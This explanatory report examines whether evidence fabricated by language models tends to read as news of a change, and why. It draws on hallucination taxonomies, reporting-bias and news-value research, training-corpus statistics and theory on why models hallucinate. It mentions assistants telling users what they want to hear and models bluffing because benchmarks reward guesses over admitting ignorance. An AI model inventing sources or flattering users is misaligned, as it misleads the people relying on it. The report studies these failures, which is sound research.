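# Does evidence fabricated by language models take the form of news of change, and why?

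## What counts as fabricated evidence and as news of change

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. Some of this text is false or unsupported but written in the same confident tone as the rest, and researchers call it hallucination. Fabricated evidence is one kind of hallucination, in which a user wants support for a claim and the model supplies a source, event, quotation or figure that does not exist. It can read like a news report of a change, such as a council scrapping a rule or a minister changing sides. Whether fabricated evidence tends to take that form, and why it would, is an open question.

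Take a museum that charges for entry, and a user who asks a chatbot to show that entry is free. No real evidence for the claim exists. A model that answers anyway could write any of these:

- The museum announced in March that it was dropping its charge.
- The museum's web page "Free Entry for All" gives the details. (There is no such page.)
- "Nobody should have to pay to see these rooms," the director has said. (The director never said it.)
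- Last year 94 per cent of visitors paid nothing. (Nobody counted.)
- The museum has never charged for entry.

All five are false, and any of them might satisfy a hurried reader. Only the announcement is news of change, because it presupposes that there was a charge and reports that it has ended. In this report, a change story is a fabricated claim that something used to be true but no longer is, whether through a reversal, a repeal, a resignation, a death or a new policy. The flat denial at the bottom of the list is barely evidence, but it is a useful comparison because it is the plainest alternative and a model can always give it.

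### Why a fluent sentence need not be true

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The museum announced in March that it was", a token like "opening" gets a much higher probability than "purple". The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a sentence scores well when each word is likely to follow the words before it. No step checks the sentence against facts about the museum. Cossio (2025) likewise notes in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that accuracy is not the explicit goal of prediction, and that the output is accurate only to the extent that likely text is also true.

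Evidence fabricated by language models is very often news of change, because of how developers train the models. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and picks up grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on pairs of instructions and suitable responses, because a pre-trained model merely continues a text and may not answer a question. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank responses, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and training pushes the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly.

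The later stages have side effects. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) brings together two relevant findings. Kalai and colleagues showed in 2025 that tests which mark answers only as right or wrong reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that five deployed assistants systematically told users what they wanted to hear, which fits with human raters' preference for responses that agree with them. Both pressures favour giving some answer about free entry over saying "I can find no evidence of that".

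A model's training text also ends at some date, called the knowledge cutoff, and the model knows little or nothing about the world after it. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model with a September 2023 cutoff that names Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris held the Games in 2024. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. This helps, but Shao (2025) points out in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that hallucinations persist and that search introduces errors of its own. In February 2025, for example, Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers.

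None of this shows in the wording of the text. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) notes that older and simpler language models often produced plain nonsense, which made their errors easy to spot. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) drops plausible wording from the definition of hallucination, on the grounds that nearly everything a current model writes is plausibly worded. So we can't tell from the fluent wording of the March announcement whether the museum made it.

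### How researchers sort hallucinations

If fabrications do lean towards news of change, one of the many existing tables of error types might already show it. The oldest distinctions in these tables come from machine translation and summarisation, where a reader can check the model's output against the document it worked from. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. A related distinction is between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither supports nor refutes. Alansari and Luqman illustrate both with *Pride and Prejudice*. A model that names Charles Dickens as the author contradicts the reference answer. If it instead names the right author and adds that she finished the manuscript in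 1797, it goes beyond the reference answer, though the addition may be true.

Chatbots often work without a source document, so Huang and colleagues reclassified hallucinations as failures of either factuality or faithfulness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this division. Within factuality, Huang and colleagues distinguish contradiction, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone, from fabrication. Their example of fabrication is a response claiming that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) comes closest to the idea of fabricated evidence, because it defines fabrication as cases where models "make up facts to support statements".

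Under this scheme, "The museum has never charged" is a contradiction in the museum example. The announcement, the web page, the quotation and the percentage are all fabrications, and the scheme doesn't divide them further. The extinction of the Parisian tiger is a change, but the scheme has no category for changes.

Researchers disagree about whether to count stale answers, which present outdated information as current, as hallucinations. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) calls them "outdatedness hallucination" and gives the example of a model that names a former president as the present one. Bang and colleagues exclude them because they define a hallucination as output that conflicts with the input (intrinsic) or with the training data (extrinsic), and a stale answer can reproduce the training data correctly. The choice affects any tally of change stories, because including stale answers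 raises the total and lowers the share that are change stories. The narrower definition seems better for studying fabricated evidence, since the model hasn't invented anything when it gives a stale answer.

The finer lists do not isolate news of change either. Cossio has separate headings for errors of fact, context, instruction and logic, for ethical violations, for wrongly blended facts, for nonsense, and for "temporal disorientation". The last seems closest to the March announcement, but it covers outdated facts as well as anachronisms, and its example is the false statement that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in 2016. It therefore combines two nearly opposite mistakes, reporting an old state of affairs as current and inventing a recent event. Cossio cites a figure of 12 per cent of hallucinations for this heading, but the share that are invented news of change could be even higher,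 since an invented announcement could equally be classed under fabricated facts. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, uses a similar five-part list but gives no frequencies, because the underlying studies differ too much in definitions, prompts and subject matter.

*The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) contains an early scheme that comes nearest to narrative form. Rawte and colleagues collected 75,000 passages from 15 models and had crowd workers label the sentences by the kind of false detail in them. In the museum example, the director's remark is a "virtual voice" and the percentage a "numeric nuisance". Invented or unsupported quotations were the largest category in the data. Rawte and colleagues use "silver lining" for cases in which a model builds an elaborate narrative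 from a false prompt, and one of their examples is a change story. Given the prompt "Cell phone numbers go public this month", a model wrote that numbers would become public that month under a Right to Information policy.

Yet the scheme measures how detailed and convincing these narratives are, and does not record whether anything in them changes. The example is also weak evidence of what models write by default, since the prompt already contained the change. The prompts came from *New York Times* tweets and headlines on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so one would expect the output to sound like news.

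Schemes from 2026 depend even less on what the model invented. Kim and colleagues sort errors by what happens when someone rephrases the question. If some rewording, instruction or setting produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, it is a "confabulation", psychologists' word for filling a gap in memory with invention, without intending to deceive. About ten paraphrases are enough to settle most labels. Asking about the museum's charge in ten ways would test whether any wording produces the correct price, without examining the form of the wrong answers. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) turns each response into a point on a sphere and classifies it by its position relative to the region of on-topic answers.

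Belikova and Rykov (2026) made the broadest check in *Mycelium*, where they compared the labels in a large set of hallucination benchmarks and found three families. Some benchmarks record only whether, or how badly, a text is wrong. Others record how the text relates to the evidence (supported, contradicted, unverifiable). The third family uses labels made for a particular task, such as wrong entity, faulty reasoning or, in a benchmark for summaries of dialogue, wrong tense. No label in their review marks a report of change. Müller and colleagues give a reason not to expect one, which is that the usual taxonomies define each category by the relation between the output and a reference. Even researchers who checked generated news by hand classified errors this way. For *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), they read 983 news articles written by a model and found factual hallucinations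 in about 3 per cent, with contradictions in 0.75 per cent and claims that nobody could trace in 2.25 per cent.

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that hallucinated outputs are more narrative than true ones. The finding uses a measure of how much a text reads like a story, and a text can score high on it whether or not it contains a reversal.

### A rule for recognising a change story

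No existing label is adequate, so anyone who wants to count change stories needs a rule. Narratology, the theory of storytelling, provides most of what such a rule needs. The reference article *Event and Eventfulness* defines an event as a change of state and reports a much-used formula by Gerald Prince: a minimal story consists of a state, then an active event, then a state that is the inverse of the first. Vauth, Hatzel and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Event Annotation in Literary Texts*, quote a stricter version by Wolf Schmid, in which the two states must be alike enough to compare but differ in some property. A museum that used to charge for entry and is now free meets that condition, because both states concern the same museum and they differ in whether it charges.

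For fabricated evidence, this gives four things to look for in the answer:

1. a subject, such as the museum;
2. an earlier state of that subject, which the text either states or presupposes;
3. a later state, incompatible with the earlier one and bearing on the user's claim;
4. an event that leads from one to the other and has a place in time, if only "recently" or "this month".

"The museum announced in March that it was dropping its charge" has all four. The word "dropping" implies the earlier state, because the museum must have had a charge to drop. The invented web page, quotation and percentage have no earlier state, and "The museum has never charged" rules one out.

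Without the second condition, nearly any event would qualify, because before every event there was a time when it had not happened. For example, a reader of "Murakami won the Nobel Prize in 2016" can infer an earlier state in which he had not won, but the sentence does not include it, and the same is true of every winner of any prize. A careful coder would leave this example out, or list it separately with other doubtful cases and report the total with and without them. The Parisian tiger example meets the condition, because an extinct species must once have lived and the response gives 1889 as the tower's date.

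Invented studies are harder to classify. Suppose the model writes: "A new study, published in March, found that most visitors enter free." The date and the word "new" make this feel like news, but the study changes only what people know, not the museum itself. *Event and Eventfulness* reports Tzvetan Todorov's distinction between changes of situation and changes of cognition. Under the rule above, the study is not a change story. It would become one, with expert opinion as its subject, if the model wrote that the study had overturned a long-standing belief that the museum charges for entry. Such cases should be marked separately, because a user who asks about prices has not learned of any change in prices.

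The lawsuit sentence, "In March a visitor sued the museum over its entry charge," reports an attempt at a change, but the charge stands. The rule excludes it because a pending suit doesn't show that entry is free. The rule would include "A court ruled in March that the museum must stop charging." *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models represent the course of a story, uses a different criterion. Its coding scheme includes notable attempts at a change even when they fail, which makes sense for fiction, where a failed escape is as much a part of the plot as a successful one. An invented precedent, of the kind that Rawte and colleagues mention from a lawyer's filing in a suit against an airline, is normally just a citation to something that does not exist. It counts only if the imaginary court is supposed to have reversed an earlier rule.

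Two people can apply a rule like this and still disagree. Vauth and colleagues had students of literature label the verb phrases in four German prose texts. Overall agreement was good, at 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but agreement on "change of state" was very poor. In Kleist's *Das Erdbeben in Chili*, whenever one student labelled a phrase a change of state, the other labelled it an ordinary process. In the chapters from Fontane's *Effi Briest*, they agreed on about one such phrase in eight. These results rest on very few phrases, because only about one in a hundred received the label, and the scheme required a single verb phrase to express the whole change. Coders who judge a complete answer should do better. But a high overall score can hide poor agreement on the label being counted, so a count of change stories should report agreement on that label separately.

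### Frequency, excess and cause

With a rule in hand, the suspicion that models fabricate news of change breaks up into three questions, which people easily run together.

Measuring how often fabrications are change stories requires collecting fabricated evidence and counting the change stories in it. It also requires deciding what to collect, because answers about mutable facts (those that can change over time), such as entry charges and office-holders, will yield more change stories than answers about fixed facts such as birthplaces.

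Accurate answers also contain reports of change, since museums do drop charges and courts do overturn rulings. We therefore need to compare *f*, the share of change stories among fabrications, with *t*, the share of genuine reports of change among true answers to comparable questions. Fabrication itself makes news of change more likely only if *f* is clearly larger than *t*. If both were 30 per cent, a user might meet invented reversals every week even though fabrications were no more likely than true answers to report change.

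What causes it? One possible cause is the training text, which may over-represent change because people write more about what happens than about what stays the same (reporting bias). Another is the need to fit a false claim to facts the model already holds. The wording of the question may also be a cause, especially when it contains a false premise, such as that a law still in force has been repealed. These causes can operate together, and some could produce change stories even if *f* and *t* were equal. No study so far appears to have measured either share, so the evidence on all three questions is indirect.

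## The view that models copy a record in which change is over-reported

Suppose the museum has charged for entry for ten years. No newspaper will have reported that it still does. If the trustees drop the charge next spring, the local paper will report it, national papers may follow, and travel sites will repeat the news for months. Language models learn from what people have written, and journalists mostly mention an entry charge when it starts, stops, rises or falls. So when a user asks for evidence that entry is free and the model writes something like a news item, the item is most likely to be about the museum dropping its charge.

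On this view, models fabricate news of change because they imitate human writing, in which change appears far out of proportion to how often it happens. Even a perfect imitator, with no added bias toward dramatic stories, would do the same. The explanation requires both that people over-report change and that models reproduce the imbalance instead of correcting for it. The evidence for the first claim is good, though mostly indirect, while the evidence for the second is older and mixed.

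### What people leave unwritten

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use "reporting bias" for the gap between how common something is in the world and how often text mentions it. They wrote for people who build databases of common knowledge from text, and who tended to assume that whatever text mentions often is common. To show that this assumption fails, Gordon and Van Durme looked up how often phrases appeared in a collection of about a trillion words from the web of around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". "Won the race" was more than six times as frequent as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

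Their crash figures suggest how large the distortion can get. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and aeroplanes about once every 80 million, yet plane crashes appeared in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Dividing mentions by crashes gives roughly 7,300 per plane crash and fewer than three per motorcycle crash. The division is crude, since the text also covers other years and countries, but the ratio is over 2,700 to 1, so a large gap would remain even after a substantial correction.

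Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why people write like this. One comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they leave out what the listener already knows or can infer. The other is that people talk about what interests them. So the more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the main point of a sentence, and unusual but trivial facts, such as a scratch on someone's arm, also go unreported.

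None of these counts compares change with persistence. Murder and breathing are both events, and being late is no more of a change than being on time. If people report the unexpected, it follows that they report change only if they also expect things to stay as they are. That assumption seems safe for most policies, prices and office-holders over a short period. Gordon and Van Durme list the persistence of solid objects among the facts so basic that text hardly ever states them, and the same reasoning applies to what a museum charges from one week to the next.

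They also point out that unstated knowledge does show up in what a sentence takes for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. Similarly, the word "dropping" in the museum's announcement implies that there had been a charge. A news archive may therefore mention the old charge mainly in articles about its end, and a model trained on that archive would be exposed to the two together.

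Two details in the paper count against the view. Red hair is mentioned more often than its real frequency would predict, but "brown hair" still appears more often than "red hair" (about 595,000 times against 383,000). So change could be heavily over-reported and still make up a minority of what people write about a subject. Gordon and Van Durme also remark that text contains a great many statements that George Bush is president, which was no longer true when they wrote. Writers constantly mention current facts in passing, and those sentences remain on the web after the facts have changed. A model that copied those frequencies would give outdated answers rather than report changes.

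### What editors select

Reporting bias varies with the kind of text, and the bias towards change is probably strongest in news. The classic account of what makes an event newsworthy is Galtung and Ruge's *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965). They compare the world to a huge number of radio stations broadcasting at once, and ask which signals a listener turning the dial would notice. From this they derive eight factors, and add four more that they expect to depend on culture.

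Several of the twelve favour reports of change. A daily newspaper suits events that begin and end between one issue and the next, so a murder fits better than a country's slow development. In their example, the building of a dam goes unnoticed but its inauguration makes the news. Editors also prefer the rare and unexpected to the regular and repetitive, and they prefer events that they can present as the act of a named person or organisation. The museum's March announcement meets all of these preferences because it happens on one day, breaks a routine and is the act of a named organisation, whereas ten years of charging for entry is a routine with no single date to report.

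However, change is not one of the factors, and other kinds of event satisfy them equally well. The visitor's lawsuit over the museum's charge, for instance, has a date, a named actor and a conflict. One of Galtung and Ruge's factors also works against reports of change, because people notice what fits their expectations. News is in one sense "olds", and an unexpected event is reported only if it is also familiar enough to make sense.

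They arrived at these factors by reasoning and say that they had no observations of journalists at work. Later researchers tried to check the theory, but *International News*, a critique in the *Journal of Peace Research*, calls most of those tests far from satisfactory, in part because they neglected data from outside the media. That is a serious problem for any claim about over-reporting, because checking one requires comparing what newspapers printed with a separate list of what happened.

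In *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) have better data on what newspapers print. They read 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers in November 2014 and coded each against the ten news values they had drawn up in 2001. Bad news was the most common, with 442 stories, followed by surprise with 345. They then expanded the list to fifteen values, adding, among others, conflict, exclusivity and the likelihood that readers will share a story online.

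Neither list contains change, but some of the definitions cover many kinds of it. Bad news includes death, defeat and job loss, and good news includes recoveries and cures. Two of the headlines they discuss show why we can't simply count all bad news as change. "Britain Bars US 'Pick-up artist'" reports a new decision that ends someone's freedom to enter the country. "EU Must Change or We Quit" reports a threat, and nothing has changed yet.

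They also found that 221 of the 711 stories, nearly a third, were follow-ups on subjects already in the news. Galtung and Ruge had predicted this too, saying that once editors have treated something as news, they go on doing so for a while even if little more happens. So there can be many articles about a single change and none about a policy that stayed the same.

### A thousand policies

In a made-up example, 20 of 1,000 policies change in a given year. Each change draws 50 articles, while there is one article for every ten unchanged policies. The 20 changes then produce 1,000 articles and the other 980 policies produce 98. About 91 per cent of the articles report a change, although only 2 per cent of the policies changed.

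In general, if a fraction *p* of policies change, each change draws *a* articles and each unchanged policy draws *b*, the share of articles that report change is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters. In the example it is 500 to 1, which is well below the crude ratio for plane and motorcycle crashes. If 2 per cent of policies change, a ratio of 49 to 1 is enough for half of the articles to report change.

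The result depends heavily on these assumptions, as a few variations show:

| Articles per changed policy | Articles per unchanged policy | Share of articles reporting change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 51% |
| 50 | 1 | 51% |
| 50 | 5 | 17% |

The row with five articles per change is realistic for a training set, because developers commonly remove duplicate pages. If 45 of the 50 articles are near-copies of one agency report, removing them brings the share down to about half. Articles that journalists have rewritten in their own words would remain in the set.

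The bottom row is closer to the web as a whole than to the news. A museum that charges for entry puts the price on its own site, and ticket sellers, guidebooks and tourist boards repeat it. With five such pages for each unchanged policy, reports of change make up only about a sixth of the total. So the argument is much stronger for news writing than for text in general, and stronger for obscure regulations that nobody lists than for prices that many pages list.

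This view also implies that if most coverage of policies reports change, then most genuine evidence about policies will too, because it comes from the same record. The share of change reports among true answers (*t*) will then be about as high as the share among fabrications (*f*). Over-reporting can thus explain why invented change stories are common, but not why change would be more common among fabrications than among true answers. For that, a model would have to rely more heavily on the usual pattern when it lacks the fact.

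### How much of the training text is news

If the argument is mainly about news, it matters how much news models' training data contains. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) estimate this for English-language web text of the kind developers use for pre-training. They defined 24 formats, such as news article, product page and tutorial, had a large language model label a sample of web pages, and trained small classifiers on those labels. They then ran the classifiers over a cleaned collection of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

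News articles make up 9.0 per cent of that collection. Organisations' own news, a separate format that includes press releases and would include the museum's announcement, makes up another 3.4 per cent. Personal blogs are by far the largest format.

Developers rarely train on such a collection as it stands. They first apply a quality filter, a program that scores pages and keeps the best. Wettig and colleagues compared two of them. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext looks for pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. These are the shares of five formats before and after filtering, in per cent:

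| Format | Unfiltered | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Organisations' own news | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Knowledge article | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |

Both filters reduce the combined share of the two news formats, from about 12 per cent to 9 per cent with one filter and less than 5 per cent with the other. DCLM-fasttext removes most of the press releases. On its face, this counts against the view that models pick up change from the news.

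But the filters cut product pages even more than news. These pages describe goods and services and are one of the places where a standing price appears. Before filtering, there is less text from news articles than from product pages. Afterwards, there is about 1.6 times as much with FineWeb-Edu and 1.4 times as much with DCLM-fasttext. For a question about what something costs, filtering might therefore shift the balance from plain statements of the price towards reports of change, even though it reduces news overall. However, both filters also increase the share of knowledge articles, the format of encyclopedias, which state standing facts too. The figures don't show which effect is larger.

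News also reaches models through pages that are not news articles. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus!*, classified OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. Only 5 per cent of it counted as news and 42 per cent as argument, a genre that includes opinion columns and political blogs. Yet three of its largest topics were current affairs, with American politics prominent. People who argue about politics online often argue about something that has just happened, so the 5 per cent figure probably understates how much of the text is about recent events. GPT-2 is long out of date, but the same reasoning would apply to blogs and comment sections in a newer collection.

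News is a much larger part of the web in some other languages. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, describe CLASSLA-web 2.0, which contains 38 million web texts (17 billion words) that they gathered in 2024 in seven South Slavic languages. News is the largest genre in all seven, with more than 70 per cent of texts in Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin, and 30 to 40 per cent in Croatian and Slovenian.

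These figures aren't directly comparable with the 9 per cent for English, since the two teams used different categories and collected pages in different ways. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest a test. If a larger share of news in the training text leads a model to fabricate more stories of change, it should fabricate more of them when answering in Macedonian than in English. A positive result would be good evidence for the view, but a negative one would be hard to interpret, because a multilingual model can carry over what it has learned from English.

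The labels in these collections cover format, genre and topic, so they measure the amount of news but not how much of it reports a change. The topics give a reason not to assume that most of it does. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues found that sport was the most common news topic in most of the seven languages, and made up a fifth of all news texts in Macedonian. Most match reports announce a result without reversing anything, so they would not count under the rule for change stories unless, say, a champion lost the title.

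*Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) presents an index of the text of 1.36 billion news articles that Common Crawl collected between August 2016 and April 2026, and the index can count any phrase in them within milliseconds. Researchers could use it to compare how often "has scrapped its entry charge" and "still charges for entry" appear, or "will no longer" and "will continue to". The measured counts could then replace the invented numbers in the example of the thousand policies.

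Such counts would need care, because the same change can appear in hundreds of wordings, and "will no longer" also appears in threats, denials and predictions. Lazzaroni and colleagues deliberately kept duplicate articles so that researchers can study how stories spread, and this would inflate the counts for any change that a news agency reported. The archive also contains no visitor pages or price lists. Phrase counts alone would not provide an independent record of how many charges really changed, which is the kind of record the critics of Galtung and Ruge asked for.

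### Whether models correct for the bias

The argument so far has assumed that a model reproduces the proportions in its training text, but there is evidence against this. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, using the colours of everyday objects. Most bananas that people eat are yellow, but because everyone knows this, "green banana" appears more often than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, also ranked green first when completing a sentence about the colour of most bananas.

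Liu and colleagues gave models the sentence "It is known that most bananas have the color", with 521 different objects in place of bananas, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to eleven colour words with human judgments. Choosing the colour that occurs most often next to the object's name in Google's books gave the right answer for 36 per cent of the objects, about the same as the small models in an earlier study. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), reached 65 per cent after seeing five worked examples. On objects with a single typical colour, where reporting bias should reduce accuracy most, PaLM reached 81 per cent and the word counts 44 per cent.

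The trend with size counts even more against the copying view. As PaLM grew from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters, its answers agreed more closely with human judgments and slightly less closely with the word counts. If models merely learned the frequencies of phrases, a larger model should have learned them better.

Liu and colleagues caution that they counted only colours right next to the object's name, and that longer passages in the training text may well state that bananas are yellow. A model might also have learned that writers seldom put unusual colours in sentences with "most". In either case, the larger models would still be following their training text, but in a more sophisticated way than counting neighbouring words.

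The scores also depended on the prompt. Without any worked examples, the largest PaLM got 43 per cent, not far above the word counts, and a single example raised this to 64. The knowledge was evidently already in the model, and its answers reflected it more often when the prompt made clear what kind of answer was wanted. A request for evidence of free entry gives no such guidance, because it is for a particular piece of support and doesn't mention what most museums do.

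Events may also be harder for models to learn about than colours. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that models assign to two similar sentences. The models almost always gave a possible event a higher probability than an impossible one, as with "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". They were far less consistent, though still better than chance, when both events were possible but one was much likelier, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Kauf and colleagues mention reporting bias as one reason it is hard to learn from text how common events are.

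A museum dropping its admission charge is one of the difficult cases, because it is possible but uncommon. If a model distinguishes poorly between likely and unlikely events, little would stop it from generating this one. The study supports the view only loosely, however, because its sentence pairs test who does what to whom, or which object suits an action, and none compares a change with things staying the same. Kauf and colleagues also tested only pre-trained models, not chatbots.

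The models in both studies, including GPT-3 and PaLM, are several generations behind the chatbots of 2026, which would very probably name the colour of a banana correctly and may be much better at judging how likely an event is. If the improvement with size that Liu and colleagues found has continued, the simple version of the view, in which models overestimate how common change is because it appears so often in their training text, has become less plausible with each generation.

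A narrower version of this view is still plausible, in which a model correctly estimates that few museums change their charges in a given year but still writes that a particular one did. This is possible because estimating how often something happens and writing a piece of evidence are different tasks. Similarly, a novelist who knows that murder is rare will still put one in a detective story, because detective stories usually have one. It would be easy to test the two versions by asking a current model how many museums in a hundred dropped their entry charge last year and then, in a separate conversation, asking it for evidence that a particular museum is free. If the estimate is low and the evidence is still an announcement that the museum recently dropped its charge, the model has picked up a habit of news writing rather than a false picture of how often museums change their charges.

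## How a model that lacks a fact falls back on familiar patterns

A habit of news writing matters here only if models fall back on it when they lack a fact, rather than staying silent or producing noise. *From Loops to Oops (2024)* treats three faults as fallbacks of the same kind: repeating an earlier phrase, continuing in a fixed pattern (such as the same sentence with a new name each time), and hallucinating. Larger models tended to use the more complex fallbacks, so a strong model may produce a fluent falsehood where a weak one would repeat itself.

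Researchers have a fairly complete statistical theory of why models give false answers, but they have less evidence about what those answers look like. Most of that evidence comes from experiments on other questions.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, start with facts that can't be worked out from a rule. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model can learn that "sandwich" often follows "tuna", but other people's lunches don't reveal what she ate. By contrast, a model can learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to numbers it hasn't seen before. A small museum's entry charge is more like her lunch than like a sum, because no rule determines it, although the country and the type of museum give some clue.

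We can estimate how many such facts the training text leaves out with a method Alan Turing devised, now called the Good–Turing estimate. The share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. An item that occurred only once could easily have been missed, so other items like it probably were. Suppose a tiny archive has ten statements about entry charges, five about one famous museum, three about another, and one each about two small museums. Two of the ten statements are about museums that occur once, so about 20 per cent of further statements should be about museums missing from the archive. Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the reasoning is the same for ten billion.

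The argument also depends on calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities match how often things occur in real text, and pre-training pushes models towards this. In the example, a calibrated model has to reserve about 20 per cent of its probability for facts it has not seen. But it can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, and because there are vastly more false ones, nearly all of the reserved probability goes to them.

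Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended this to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They assume that the training text has no errors and that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from the possible ones. Then, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *N* is the number of training examples; *s* is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by *N*; *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question; and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

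Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays. Suppose a model is trained on 100 million examples, and 20 per cent of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. The second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model must give a wrong birthday at least 18 per cent of the time. With only a million examples, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the minimum error rate falls to less than 8 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about *s*, so for large training sets the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

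The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, though it is badly calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that puts probability on statements outside its training data will almost certainly hallucinate, calibrated or not, and more training data alone won't prevent it. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration (2025)* tested the relationship and reports that the coefficients varied a great deal with the model and the data, so the formula is more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

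### A count of errors without their form

These theorems bound how many errors a model makes, but their assumptions leave open whether the errors are news of change. In the simplest version, every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. If "The museum dropped its charge in March" and "The museum has never charged" are both missing, they are equally likely, and a model could make the required number of errors with statements of either kind.

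Kalai and Vempala also assume a world that does not change. As Das and Srivastava point out, the framework defines truth only by whether a statement can occur in the source of the training text. An old price that still occurs there counts as a fact. The theory therefore cannot represent the difference between a stale answer and an invented reversal.

Kalai and Vempala argue that there is no statistical reason for models to invent titles of academic papers, because a real paper appears on many pages, such as its authors' websites and several indexes. If a museum dropped its admission charge and the press covered it, that fact would also appear on many pages. The fact that a small museum kept charging may appear on one page or none. If so, the facts that models miss are disproportionately about things that stayed the same.

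Falling back on familiar patterns could explain a higher share of change stories among fabrications (*f*) than among true answers (*t*), which the over-reporting of change could not explain by itself. A model can cite the standing admission price of a museum it knows well, but for one it hardly knows, it has to draw on what people write about museums in general, and much of that may be news of change. Nobody seems to have checked whether missing facts are distributed this way.

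### Tests that reward a guess

After pre-training, developers could still teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine work like this and the other gives partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, makes the same case.

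One proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of one half, a wrong answer loses a full point. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, so the model does better to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues also note that bluffs are often oddly specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". The museum's announcement "in March" has the same false precision, but so does an invented visitor statistic. These tests also have an answer key, whereas the only right answer to a request to support a false claim is that there is no evidence. The incentive to guess helps to explain why a chatbot makes something up, but not why it would make up news rather than another kind of evidence.

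### The typical answer as a default

A model's guess tends to be a typical one partly because of the order in which models learn. *How do language models learn facts? (2025)* tracked models as they learned made-up facts about individuals. The models first learned overall statistics, such as which answers were common. Their performance then stalled for a while before they learned who had which attribute. As soon as they had learned facts about particular individuals, they also began to give overconfident answers about individuals they had never seen.

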